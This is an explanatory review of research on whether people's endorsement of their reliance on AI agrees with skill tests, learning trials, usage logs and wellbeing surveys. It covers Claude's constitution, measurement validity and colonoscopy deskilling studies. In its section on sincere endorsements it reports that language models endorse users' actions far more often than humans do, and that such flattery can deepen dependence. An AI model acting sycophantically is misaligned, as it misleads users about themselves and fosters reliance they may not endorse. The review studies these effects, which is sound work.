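# Checking users' endorsement of AI reliance against skill, learning and wellbeing measures

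## What does it mean to endorse one's reliance on AI?

Reliance on AI is the regular use of an AI system for something a person would otherwise do alone or ask someone else to do, such as writing code, drafting an awkward letter or talking over a bad day. Users endorse their reliance when they judge that it is good for them, or at least acceptable to them. Researchers have begun to measure how reliance affects people by testing skill and learning, tracking how much thinking users hand over to AI, and asking about loneliness and mood. These results are called outcome measures, to distinguish them from users' opinions of their reliance. The two sometimes disagree, and someone then has to decide how much to trust the user's opinion.

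The question touches a lot of people. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found in a poll that May that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. (Large language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.)

A programmer might let an AI assistant write all her code and say she is happy with that. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them, about working with its model Claude (Anthropic, 2025). One engineer took a similar view, admitting to "atrophying in my skills as a software engineer" but thinking the skills could come back if necessary, and added: "I just don't need them anymore!" Another sometimes solves a problem by hand to stay sharp, even knowing that Claude could do it. A third worried about supervision, because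 checking Claude's code takes the same skills that fade when Claude writes it. Malouf (2026) has the same worry in *Stack Underflow* and asks how he can manage what he is forgetting how to do himself.

How to test whether the contented programmer is right depends on which of her beliefs is in doubt. If she believes her old skills would come back quickly, a few weeks of coding without the assistant could prove her wrong. If she believes she no longer needs them, whether she is right depends on whether she can still catch the assistant's mistakes and on what her next job demands. But she may also simply think that what she gains from the assistant is worth the loss of skill, and a test score alone can't refute that.

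### The standard in Claude's constitution

Anthropic has written a criterion for cases like hers into its "constitution" for Claude, a document published on 21 January 2026 that sets out the values and behaviour it wants from the model. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The company calls it a living document and promises to keep the current version on its website, where the page still opened with the same text in late November 2026. It also warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document. The passage on reliance is therefore good evidence of what one developer is aiming for, but not of how Claude's users are faring.

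*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should avoid fostering excessive engagement or reliance when this is not in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. Claude should then provide the code, and an unrequested tutorial would get in the way. The example fits the document's wider concern about paternalism, which includes the views that users have a right to make decisions about their own lives and that Claude should not lecture them.

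There are two exceptions. The first is when the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, because giving them code without explanation then works against something they want. The second is when Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in the person's interest. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who relies on Claude for emotional support. They want Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Both exceptions draw on a contrast between media built to hold attention and a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friendship does them good and not out of compulsion.

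The word "would" in the criterion refers to a judgement that the person may never actually make, and the constitution includes no procedure for finding out what that judgement would be. Nor is it explicit about how much the person has to know. Someone who falsely believes that her debugging is as good as ever could reflect on her reliance and approve of it, but that can hardly be the judgement the criterion refers to. A more usable reading is that endorsement on reflection means the judgement a user would reach after thinking it over with accurate information about the effects. On this reading, the outcome measures matter directly because they supply that information.

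### Use, satisfaction, endorsement and reflection

People can keep using a product without endorsing that use on reflection. Continued use is the thing most easily mistaken for endorsement, and companies can count it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which users' choices in the moment differ from what they want overall, and the platform observes only their engagement. Some of these users spend long sessions on the platform and get very little out of them. A model can only show that this is possible. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real people. Its experiments asked college students about TikTok and Instagram, with incentives attached to their answers, and found active users who would prefer that the platform did not exist. The platforms make people who stay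 away worse off, so a student can have good reason to join and still wish the platform did not exist. An office where everyone else codes with AI might work the same way, though the paper did not study that.

AI users, too, do not always approve of their own use. In the poll by Rainie and Anderson, 39% of chatbot users said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers, and 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts. Most users nonetheless reported generally positive reactions. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern among software developers, of whom 86.9% used AI to generate code and 64.2% named skill degradation as a challenge.

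Being satisfied with a single answer is different from endorsing one's reliance on AI. Chatbot users can show satisfaction with a thumbs-up, and developers have used such feedback to train models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the exchange would lead users to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential, but in the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate. Some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings and the regret were both sincere, but the regret came later and was about having sent the message,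 not about the quality of the answer.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe human preferences as layered, running from momentary wants to practical goals, then to long-term commitments and identity, and then to values. A thumbs-up given seconds after a reply probably reflects mostly momentary wants and practical goals. Whether a person is glad to have become someone who asks a chatbot what to text back is a matter of identity and values, and the interface includes no question about it.

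A stated endorsement comes closer. The programmer gives one when someone asks whether her reliance is good for her and she says yes. Her answer is her own judgment of the reliance as a whole. But it may depend on who is asking. The employees in Anthropic's survey did not answer anonymously, and the product was their employer's, so Anthropic cautions that they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. The wording of the question matters too. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing measures of AI dependence did not match young adults' own reports of whether they were dependent.

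Researchers can observe use, satisfaction and stated endorsement, but not endorsement on reflection, which is a judgement made under conditions that seldom hold. They can only try to create those conditions and see what people then say. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes one attempt, with people who take subjective personal questions to a chatbot. Participants saw trends in their own AI use, which surprised them. Asked how their current use compared with their ideal amount, 25 of 52 said it was about right, 23 said it was more than they would like, and 4 said it was less. Sixteen wanted to change how they make decisions, for instance by trusting their instincts more. The study goes only part of the way to endorsement on reflection, because participants learned how they had been using AI but not what that use had done to them. Still, their surprise suggests that many people endorse their AI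 use without a good grasp of even how much they use it.

### Why a sincere endorsement can mislead

Even if the programmer is honest and nobody is pressing her for a particular answer, her endorsement can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with how carefully she thinks.

To know whether an AI assistant has been good for her, a user would have to compare the past year with the same year without it, which she hasn't experienced. If she now finds databases easier, the assistant may have taught her, or she may have learned simply from another year of work. Questionnaires often ask people to make this comparison anyway. Employees in Anthropic's survey estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. That may well be about right, but they couldn't observe what they would have done without it.

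Losses may also come late, or stay hidden for as long as the tool works. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes skill atrophy in programming as the gradual deterioration of abilities that people stop practising. Losing an existing skill this way is called deskilling. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team reported an older case in 2018, which Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* recounts. Accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade, and when it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. If someone had asked them in their ninth year whether the software was good for them, they would have had little reason to say no. Everyday success with AI is poor evidence that people have kept their skills, because they can succeed without understanding what they did. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding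 agents (AI systems that write and edit programs with little supervision) let users finish tasks without comprehending the code.

Most awkwardly, the assistant may change the standard by which the user judges it. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research on how preferences form, which suggests that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Tools also affect what people come to want by drawing their attention to some things and away from others. One engineer in Anthropic's interviews had believed he loved writing code, but concluded after working with Claude that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". He may have discovered something true about himself, or his idea of a good working day may have shifted to fit the only kind now available. His remark is consistent with both explanations, and he may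 not be able to tell which is right.

An assistant can also influence the standard through what it tells the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), almost all the language models endorsed users' actions much more often than humans did. This tendency to agree with and flatter the user is usually called sycophancy. A person who asks a sycophantic chatbot whether she relies on it too much is unlikely to get a critical answer. Flattery may also increase reliance. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, young adults who called themselves dependent said that a chatbot's validation of their thoughts and feelings somewhat increased their use, while for the others it had almost no effect.

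All of this also applies to people who disapprove of their own reliance. The programmer's worried colleague hasn't seen how the same year would have gone without AI either. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* notes that when developers in its survey name skill degradation as a risk, this does not establish that their ability has changed.

### Four kinds of check, and how to read them

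Researchers who want firmer evidence than opinion have mostly used four kinds of outcome measure. Tests of unaided performance measure how well a person does a task without AI. Tests of skill retention measure how much of a skill remains after a set time, also without AI. Studies of cognitive offloading examine how much people use something outside their heads to reduce the thinking or remembering a task requires. Studies of loneliness and wellbeing score people's answers to questionnaires. Whether any of these measures should match a user's endorsement is a question of convergent validity, the degree to which methods meant to measure the same thing give matching results.

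The strongest of the studies are randomised trials. Researchers randomly assign participants either to a group that gets the thing under study, such as an AI assistant, or to a control group that doesn't. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in talent, mood, motivation and everything else, so a sizeable difference at the end is probably due to the assistant. The control group lets researchers compare how people do with and without the assistant, which a single user can't do for herself.

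Scientific American describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz on what they had learned. The engineers with the assistant averaged 50%, and the control group averaged 67%. Without the control group, the 50% would mean very little, since the quiz might just have been hard.

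In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. One group had an AI model in a sidebar for 12 problems, then lost it without warning, so they couldn't prepare for the 3 that remained. The control group did the same 15 problems without help. Because everyone did the same last 3 problems unaided, the researchers could compare the groups' independent performance directly.

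Observational studies, by contrast, record what people do anyway. They can be very large, but they make it hard to separate cause from effect. If heavy chatbot users turn out to be lonelier, the chatbot may have isolated them, or lonely people may have turned to it for company. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used both designs. OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some of the users, while a separate controlled trial examined the chatbot's effects on people.

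Studies measure different things on different scales, so researchers often convert a difference between groups into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of scores within a group, and the effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by it:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / SD

The 17-point gap in the coding quiz would be one standard deviation (SD) if individual scores typically differed from their group's average by about 17 points, and half an SD if they differed by about 34. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 SD means the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 69% of the lower-scoring group.

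*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared participants who set goals with an AI chatbot, participants who used a written questionnaire, and a control group that used neither. At the first measurement, the chatbot group was more satisfied than the questionnaire group by 0.52 SD and more satisfied than the control group by 0.86 SD. At the second, its lead over the control group had shrunk to 0.32 SD (*p* = .019). The *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, here about 2%. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when that probability is below 5%. The lead over the questionnaire group was no longer significant. Although the chatbot group liked its tool best, commitment to the goals did not differ significantly between the groups at either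 time.

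## What can an outcome measure show about an endorsement?

The people in the goal-setting study liked their chatbot best, but they were not clearly more committed to their goals. This would show that they had misjudged the tool only if satisfaction and commitment measured the same thing, and there is no particular reason to think they do. Psychologists faced this problem with intelligence and personality tests decades before chatbots. The standard treatment is *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959).

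Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that any score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. When a programmer rates how much AI has improved her coding, her answer depends on her coding, her mood, how she tends to use a seven-point scale and how much she likes AI in general. Researchers can't separate these influences with a single score, so they need at least two methods that differ as much as possible. If the two give matching results, the measures have convergent validity. Agreement between very similar methods, such as the same test taken twice, shows only that the score is reliable, meaning steady, and a reliable score may still measure the wrong thing.

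Campbell and Fiske also required that measures of different things not correlate too strongly, a property they call discriminant validity. (A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the two scores have no straight-line relationship, and at 1 they rise together in a perfect straight line.) Their classic example of a test that failed this requirement is a social intelligence test that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its sense-of-humour section correlated 0.48 with the comprehension section of an ordinary mental alertness test, but only about 0.3 with the social test's own sections on remembering faces and recognising mental states. These correlations suggest that the test didn't measure a separate social ability.

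### Reading a small matrix

The multitrait-multimethod matrix puts all these correlations in one table. Suppose researchers follow 500 people through their first six months with an AI assistant to measure two traits, the benefit to their skills and the benefit to their social lives. The researchers ask about both in a questionnaire. They also record the change in each person's score on an unaided test and in the hours spent with other people, as logged by phone. The numbers below are invented.

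| | Skill, self-report | Social life, self-report | Skill, test | Social life, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, self-report | (0.80) | | | |
| Social life, self-report | 0.55 | (0.80) | | |
| Skill, test | 0.30 | 0.12 | (0.70) | |
| Social life, log | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.10 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The 0.30 and 0.25 are the convergent correlations, between two methods meant to measure the same trait. Campbell and Fiske want these to be clearly above zero and large enough to be encouraging, and both modestly meet that standard. They should also be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, and they are, since those are 0.08 and 0.12.

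The two correlations between different measures of the same trait should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured the same way, but the questionnaire's 0.55 is well above both. People who say that AI has helped their skills also tend to say that it has helped their social lives, more than the 0.10 correlation between the test and the log would suggest. Both answers probably reflect something shared, such as a general warmth towards AI, but a researcher with only the questionnaire might report that the benefits themselves tend to occur together. The last requirement is that the correlations between traits follow the same pattern whichever method researchers use. Checking this requires at least three traits, because two give only one correlation per method, which is too few to form a pattern.

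If this imaginary study failed on the 0.55, it would not be unusual. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were typical of research on individual differences. One of their examples was a study by Campbell that compared officers' ratings of their own leadership with their subordinates' ratings on 11 variables. On every variable, the two sources' ratings correlated no more strongly than a single source's ratings of different qualities.

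Users' general warmth towards AI is a nuisance when the question is about skill, but it may be a large part of what the researcher wants to measure when the question is about endorsement. Campbell and Fiske acknowledge that a response habit one tester wants to remove can be the trait another wants to study. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds its update of the matrix around that point. It analyses motivation and achievement in 18,047 students across five school subjects, using the subjects in place of methods and treating the differences between them as being as much worth studying as the traits. For AI reliance, it would be a mistake to remove the general attitude from users' answers and treat what remains as their real opinion.

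Research on AI literacy, meaning how well people understand and use AI, provides part of a real correlation matrix. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reviews a test for adults that correlated 0.58 with another knowledge test and 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy. A short version of the test gave almost the same figures, 0.59 and 0.05. Pooling three such comparisons between tests and self-ratings, with 2,765 participants, Verí estimates a correlation of 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.047 to 0.156. All three comparisons came from one research programme that used the same family of questionnaires, so some of the mismatch could be specific to those questions. However, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) used other measures and also found almost no correlation (0.01) between 116 students'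 self-report scores on generative AI and their performance on a science task.

The 0.58 agreement between the two knowledge tests is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity, because the tests use similar methods. The near-zero figures are harder to dismiss, because "I am good at using AI" is a fairly plain factual belief, and in these samples it barely predicted how people scored.

### A belief joined to a value judgement

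An endorsement combines a belief about the effects of reliance with an attitude toward them. A programmer who is glad of her AI assistant probably believes that it isn't reducing her skill, and also that she wouldn't mind if it were. An unaided coding test can check only her belief about her skill. Suppose two programmers lose the same amount of skill and get identical test results. They could still disagree about their reliance without either being mistaken, because the one who endorses it is about to move into management and the one who doesn't takes pride in her craft.

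A low correlation between endorsement and the true effect on skill could come from well-informed users who want different things. In a toy calculation, each user's endorsement is the sum of her belief about the effect on her skill and a value component covering everything else she cares about. If the two are unrelated and have equal variance across users, endorsement correlates with the true effect at only 1/√2, or about 0.71, even when every user's belief is exactly right. If values account for three quarters of the variance in endorsements, the correlation falls to 0.5.

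Strict convergent validity is too strong a requirement for an endorsement and a test score. Campbell and Fiske asked only for "some convergence, not complete congruence", even between two measures of the same trait. When measures don't converge even that much, they suggest considering whether both methods are poor, whether one of them measures something else, or whether the supposed trait isn't a single thing. The third explanation is plausible for "benefit from AI".

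A test score seems useful for checking the factual beliefs behind an endorsement, even if it doesn't match the endorsement as a whole. Suppose a programmer approves of her reliance on AI because she believes she could still write the code by hand. A researcher can ask her to write some. If she can't, her endorsement loses that support, whatever her values are. Checking such beliefs is a better use of outcome measures than correlating them with how glad people are about their reliance.

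*LLMs as Oracles* comes close to doing this, though it gave participants facts about their use of AI, not about its effects. Before seeing an analysis of their own chat logs, participants ranked how often they used AI in different roles, such as making a decision for them or setting out options. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. After seeing the analysis, nearly all accepted it as accurate, but they still had to judge for themselves whether their use should change, and they reached different conclusions. Asked for one change they would make, 19 planned to ask AI for fewer ready-made judgements and decisions, 7 wanted to expand their use, and 6 intended no change.

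The reply has two difficulties. First, people may not base their endorsements on a list of premises. If a test shows the programmer that she can no longer write the code by hand, she may say that she never needed to, and it will be hard to tell whether she thought so before the test. Researchers would have to ask for her reasons beforehand. Second, "I would not mind if it did" is partly a prediction. She may find that she minds a great deal when she can't follow a colleague's code. That would also be evidence against her endorsement, but researchers would get it by asking her again, not from her test score.

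### How noise hides agreement

Even where an endorsement does rest on a testable belief, the belief and the test can agree better than their correlation suggests. Every score contains some random error: a bad night's sleep, a lucky guess, a misread question. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people. Random error widens the spread of each set of scores without making the two sets move together, and this pulls the correlation towards zero:

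observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose the true correlation between users' beliefs about their skill and their actual skill is 0.6, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. The observed correlation will then be 0.6 × √0.42, or about 0.39. Even a true correlation of 1 would appear as about 0.65 with these measures, so it is fairer to compare 0.39 with 0.65 than with 1.

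Loss of skill is especially hard to measure because it is a difference between two scores, each with its own error. Suppose people take a good test, with a reliability of 0.85, before and after six months of AI use, and the two sets of scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.7. The reliability of the change is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.5. It is lower than the test's own reliability because subtracting one score from the other removes the skill that stayed constant but keeps the error from both.

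A lack of variety among participants has a similar effect. If nearly everyone in a sample approves of their AI use, there is little variation in approval for test scores to correlate with. Campbell and Fiske saw this in an assessment study where self-ratings bunched at the favourable end, which helped to explain why they agreed less well with other people's ratings. Studies that recruit satisfied users of a popular product may well have the same problem.

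Researchers can invert the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the correction won't always overturn a disappointing result. In the invented matrix, the correlation of 0.30 between self-reported and tested skill rises to 0.40, but the problematic 0.55 also rises, to about 0.69, so the failure remains. Even if the self-ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, their correlation with the short AI literacy test, whose reliability was 0.71, would rise only from 0.05 to about 0.08 after correction. Random error can't plausibly explain a correlation that low. Marsh and colleagues prefer to account for error from the start, by measuring each trait with several questions and estimating the correlations between the underlying traits directly.

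### When both measures are self-reports

The formula assumes that errors in one measure are unrelated to errors in the other. That is plausible for a coding test and a questionnaire given on different days, but much less plausible for two questionnaires, such as one on endorsement and one on loneliness or wellbeing. Someone who wants to appear cheerful and in control may report both that her chatbot is good for her and that she is rarely lonely. Someone having a miserable evening may report the opposite. Either way, the answers match for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's effects, a problem researchers call common method bias.

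*From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of people who program by prompting AI, lists among its limitations that all its measures came from one survey at one time, and that respondents may have overstated how carefully they check code or understated how much they rely on AI. The researchers sensibly collected answers anonymously, separated the topics into sections and asked several questions about each, but they had no independent measure to check the answers against.

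A user's mood and wish to look good can affect both her endorsement of a chatbot and her answers on a wellbeing scale, so agreement between the two should count for less than agreement between an endorsement and a test. Disagreement may count for more, because biases that push the two answers together are unlikely to explain why a user who praises her chatbot also reports being lonely. This is only a tendency, since measuring two things by the same method can also weaken the correlation between them.

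Researchers still need self-reports because some outcomes, such as loneliness, are feelings. The phone log in the invented matrix provides useful data on contact with other people, but it doesn't measure loneliness, which a person can feel even in a crowded house. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) sensibly uses logs to measure TikTok users' behaviour and surveys to measure how they feel about it. Verí similarly argues that a confidence scale in an AI questionnaire is the right instrument for measuring confidence.

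### What people say they use and what the logs record

Unlike feelings, the amount someone uses AI can be checked against logs. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies...* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) examined studies that had both self-reports and logs, mostly of phone use. Across 66 comparisons with about 52,000 participants, reported and logged use correlated at 0.38. Scales of "problematic" use, which many researchers treat as a sign of excessive use, correlated with the logs at only 0.25. Of 49 self-reported group averages, 3 were within 5% of the logged figure, 23 were too high and 23 were too low. Because the errors go in both directions, no simple adjustment will correct the reports.

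Errors in reported use can seriously distort the results of other research. Suppose that logged use truly correlates with loneliness at 0.3, and that people's errors in reporting their use are unrelated to how lonely they are. A study relying on reported use would then find a correlation of roughly 0.3 × 0.38, or 0.11, which researchers might well dismiss. But the errors may be related to wellbeing. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the size of people's errors depended on it. If lonely people overestimate their use more than others do, a survey could make heavy users look lonelier even when use and loneliness are unrelated.

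Research on AI has the same problem. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026), which analyses logs covering 77,543 enrolled students, notes that earlier studies of educational chatbots were much smaller and relied mostly on surveys. Researchers who have compared people's own accounts of their AI use with records of it have found similar gaps. The roles that participants misremembered in *LLMs as Oracles* are one example, and in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) people expected to use AI on 33% of tasks but used it on 47%.

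Logs can also be wrong, because they can miss a second device or count an app running in the background as active use. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) studied a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone and found that reported use was higher than logged use. Phone sharing may explain some of this gap, since 40% of respondents had shared their phones so that other teachers could use the chatbot. A teacher who borrowed a colleague's phone could truthfully report using the chatbot, but her use would be logged under the colleague's name. Logs are usually the better record of how much people use AI, but a mismatch doesn't by itself show that the user is wrong.

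### An average effect and one person's endorsement

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because the researchers know who received the assistant and can test everyone the same way. But it estimates an average effect, while an endorsement is one person's judgement about her own case.

The control group's average can estimate how the AI users would have done on average without the assistant, but not how any one of them would have done. In the coding quiz from Anthropic's researchers, the engineers prompted to use AI scored an average of 17 points lower than the control group. If that gap is the true average effect, every engineer may have lost 17 points, or half may have lost 34 and the rest nothing, or six in ten may have lost 40 while the other four gained 17.5. The group averages would be the same in all three cases, so an engineer who says the assistant did her no harm does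 not contradict the trial.

People in the same trial can also have very different experiences. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week experiment, average daily use was 4.35 minutes for people with a text chatbot and 6.16 minutes for people with an engaging voice chatbot. Individual use ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28 minutes a day. An average effect for the voice group therefore doesn't describe its lightest or heaviest users.

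Following the same people over time gives somewhat better evidence about individuals. In the chat logs that participants donated for *LLMs as Oracles*, the share of personal questions that asked AI for a ready-made judgement, decision or text rose over the years. The paper also compared each participant with their own earlier use, and the odds that a personal question was of this kind still rose by about 40% a year, so the increase wasn't only due to newer users being more inclined to ask such questions. But that figure is an average of 52 people's trends, and it can't show how any of them would have changed without AI.

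The invented matrix has the same gap. Its test column contains the change in each person's score over six months, although it was supposed to measure how much each person's skill benefited. Researchers can observe a junior programmer's change in score, but they can only estimate the assistant's contribution to it from data on other people. At best, then, accurate information about the effects of her reliance consists of the average and spread for people like her, plus any reasons she has to think she is an exception.

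## Do people do worse without AI after relying on it?

Researchers now have averages of this kind for several skills, which they get by letting people work with AI for a while, taking it away, and scoring what they can do alone. A low score may mean that someone never learned the skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it, or that they had the skill and lost it, which is deskilling in the strict sense. Loss is harder to study because it requires people who already have the skill and usually a long wait, so most experiments have looked at learning.

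These scores test a user's endorsement only if the researchers also ask what she thinks of her reliance, and few of them have.

### Learning something new with AI

Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for the three randomised experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, on fractions, the researchers removed the AI for the last 3 of 15 problems. They had given the model, GPT-5, each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The AI group solved 57% of the last 3 problems, while the control group solved 73% according to the project's web page, or 74% according to the paper. The AI group also skipped more of these problems, 20% against 11%. There was no penalty for skipping or answering wrongly, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

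Part of that gap is probably an artefact of how participants were excluded. The researchers wanted to leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This worked in the control group, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. After these exclusions and an attention check, the control group had shrunk from 163 people to 120, and the AI group only from 191 to 185. The control group therefore did the final problems without its weakest members, while the AI group still had nearly all of its weakest members.

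The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared and dropping those who got none right. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The control group also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen. It disappeared when the other group lost the AI, in case the sudden change of screen was itself off-putting. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a gap of 0.20 SD. This is less than half the 0.45 SD in the first experiment, and it is the more believable estimate. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily be chance.

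The third experiment found the effect in reading as well as arithmetic. It used questions in the style of the SAT, an American college entrance test. People who had used AI for five questions got 76% of the next three right without it, while the control group got 89% right. The AI group skipped 8% of those three questions, and the control group skipped 1%.

The gap is more likely to reflect the control group's extra practice than AI users forgetting fractions within ten minutes. The control group had worked through the earlier problems themselves. One of the three final fraction problems repeated an earlier one exactly, so anyone who had worked it out the first time had an advantage over someone who had copied the answer. The extra skipping in the first and third experiments suggests that some people had also become less willing to try. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so the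 experiments can't show whether the gap would last until the next day. They asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI, but the paper reports no question about whether they were glad to have relied on it.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in a trial over a school term. High-school students in Turkey practised maths with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints and withheld the answers, or with no AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but the students' scores in a later exam without it were 17% lower. The tutor removed nearly all of the harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the exam results at 0.19 SD below the control group for the plain chatbot and 0.01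 SD below for the tutor. A student who judged her progress by her practice scores would have had good reason to be pleased with the plain chatbot, but exam scores alone can't show whether students endorsed their reliance on it.

The closest evidence on people learning on the job comes from an experiment by Anthropic's researchers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Developers had to learn an unfamiliar library (a ready-made package of code) for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for a slow task. Those with an AI assistant scored 17 points lower on the coding quiz, and did worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs. On average, they didn't finish significantly faster either. Developers who handed the whole task to the AI gained some speed but learned less about the library.

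*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports an effect on the quiz of 0.74 SD, which implies that individual scores typically differed from their group's average by about 23 points. Because the trial had only 52 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The trial measured skill and speed, so it didn't test users' endorsement either, but its findings bear on one common reason for endorsing AI, which is that a developer may accept learning less in order to save time. In this trial, the assistant did not clearly save users time on average.

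Accounts of both studies mention a 17% drop, but the developers' drop was much larger. The Turkish students scored 17% lower than their control group, which is about 5 points out of 100, judging by the standard deviation that Contractor and Reyes use. The developers scored 17 points out of 100 lower than their control group, a drop of a quarter.

### Losing a skill one already has

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools now help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

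Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

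The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool, so other changes over the same period could explain the drop in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. Patients in the second period had a median age three years lower, which should reduce detection, but more of them were men, which should increase it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. However, they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advises caution about blaming the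 AI alone.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after). This is mildly reassuring, but these growths are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate decline.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors kept doing colonoscopies without AI throughout. They may instead have got used to a box appearing around anything suspicious and begun to search less thoroughly. In that case, their old habits might return once the AI had gone for good.

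*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after AI was removed. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from the first phase to the last.

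When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors were not. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may therefore be temporary. That would fit both results, but the Norwegian trial is a weak test of it. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and by the last phase they were on average about two years into the study, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two were unchanged, which is roughly what chance would produce.

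Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after their hospital introduced AI. This study has the same weakness, because the doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years. The Polish and Norwegian studies both measure an outcome, but neither reports asking doctors what they thought of relying on AI, so neither tests endorsement.

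### What eleven quarters of maths records show

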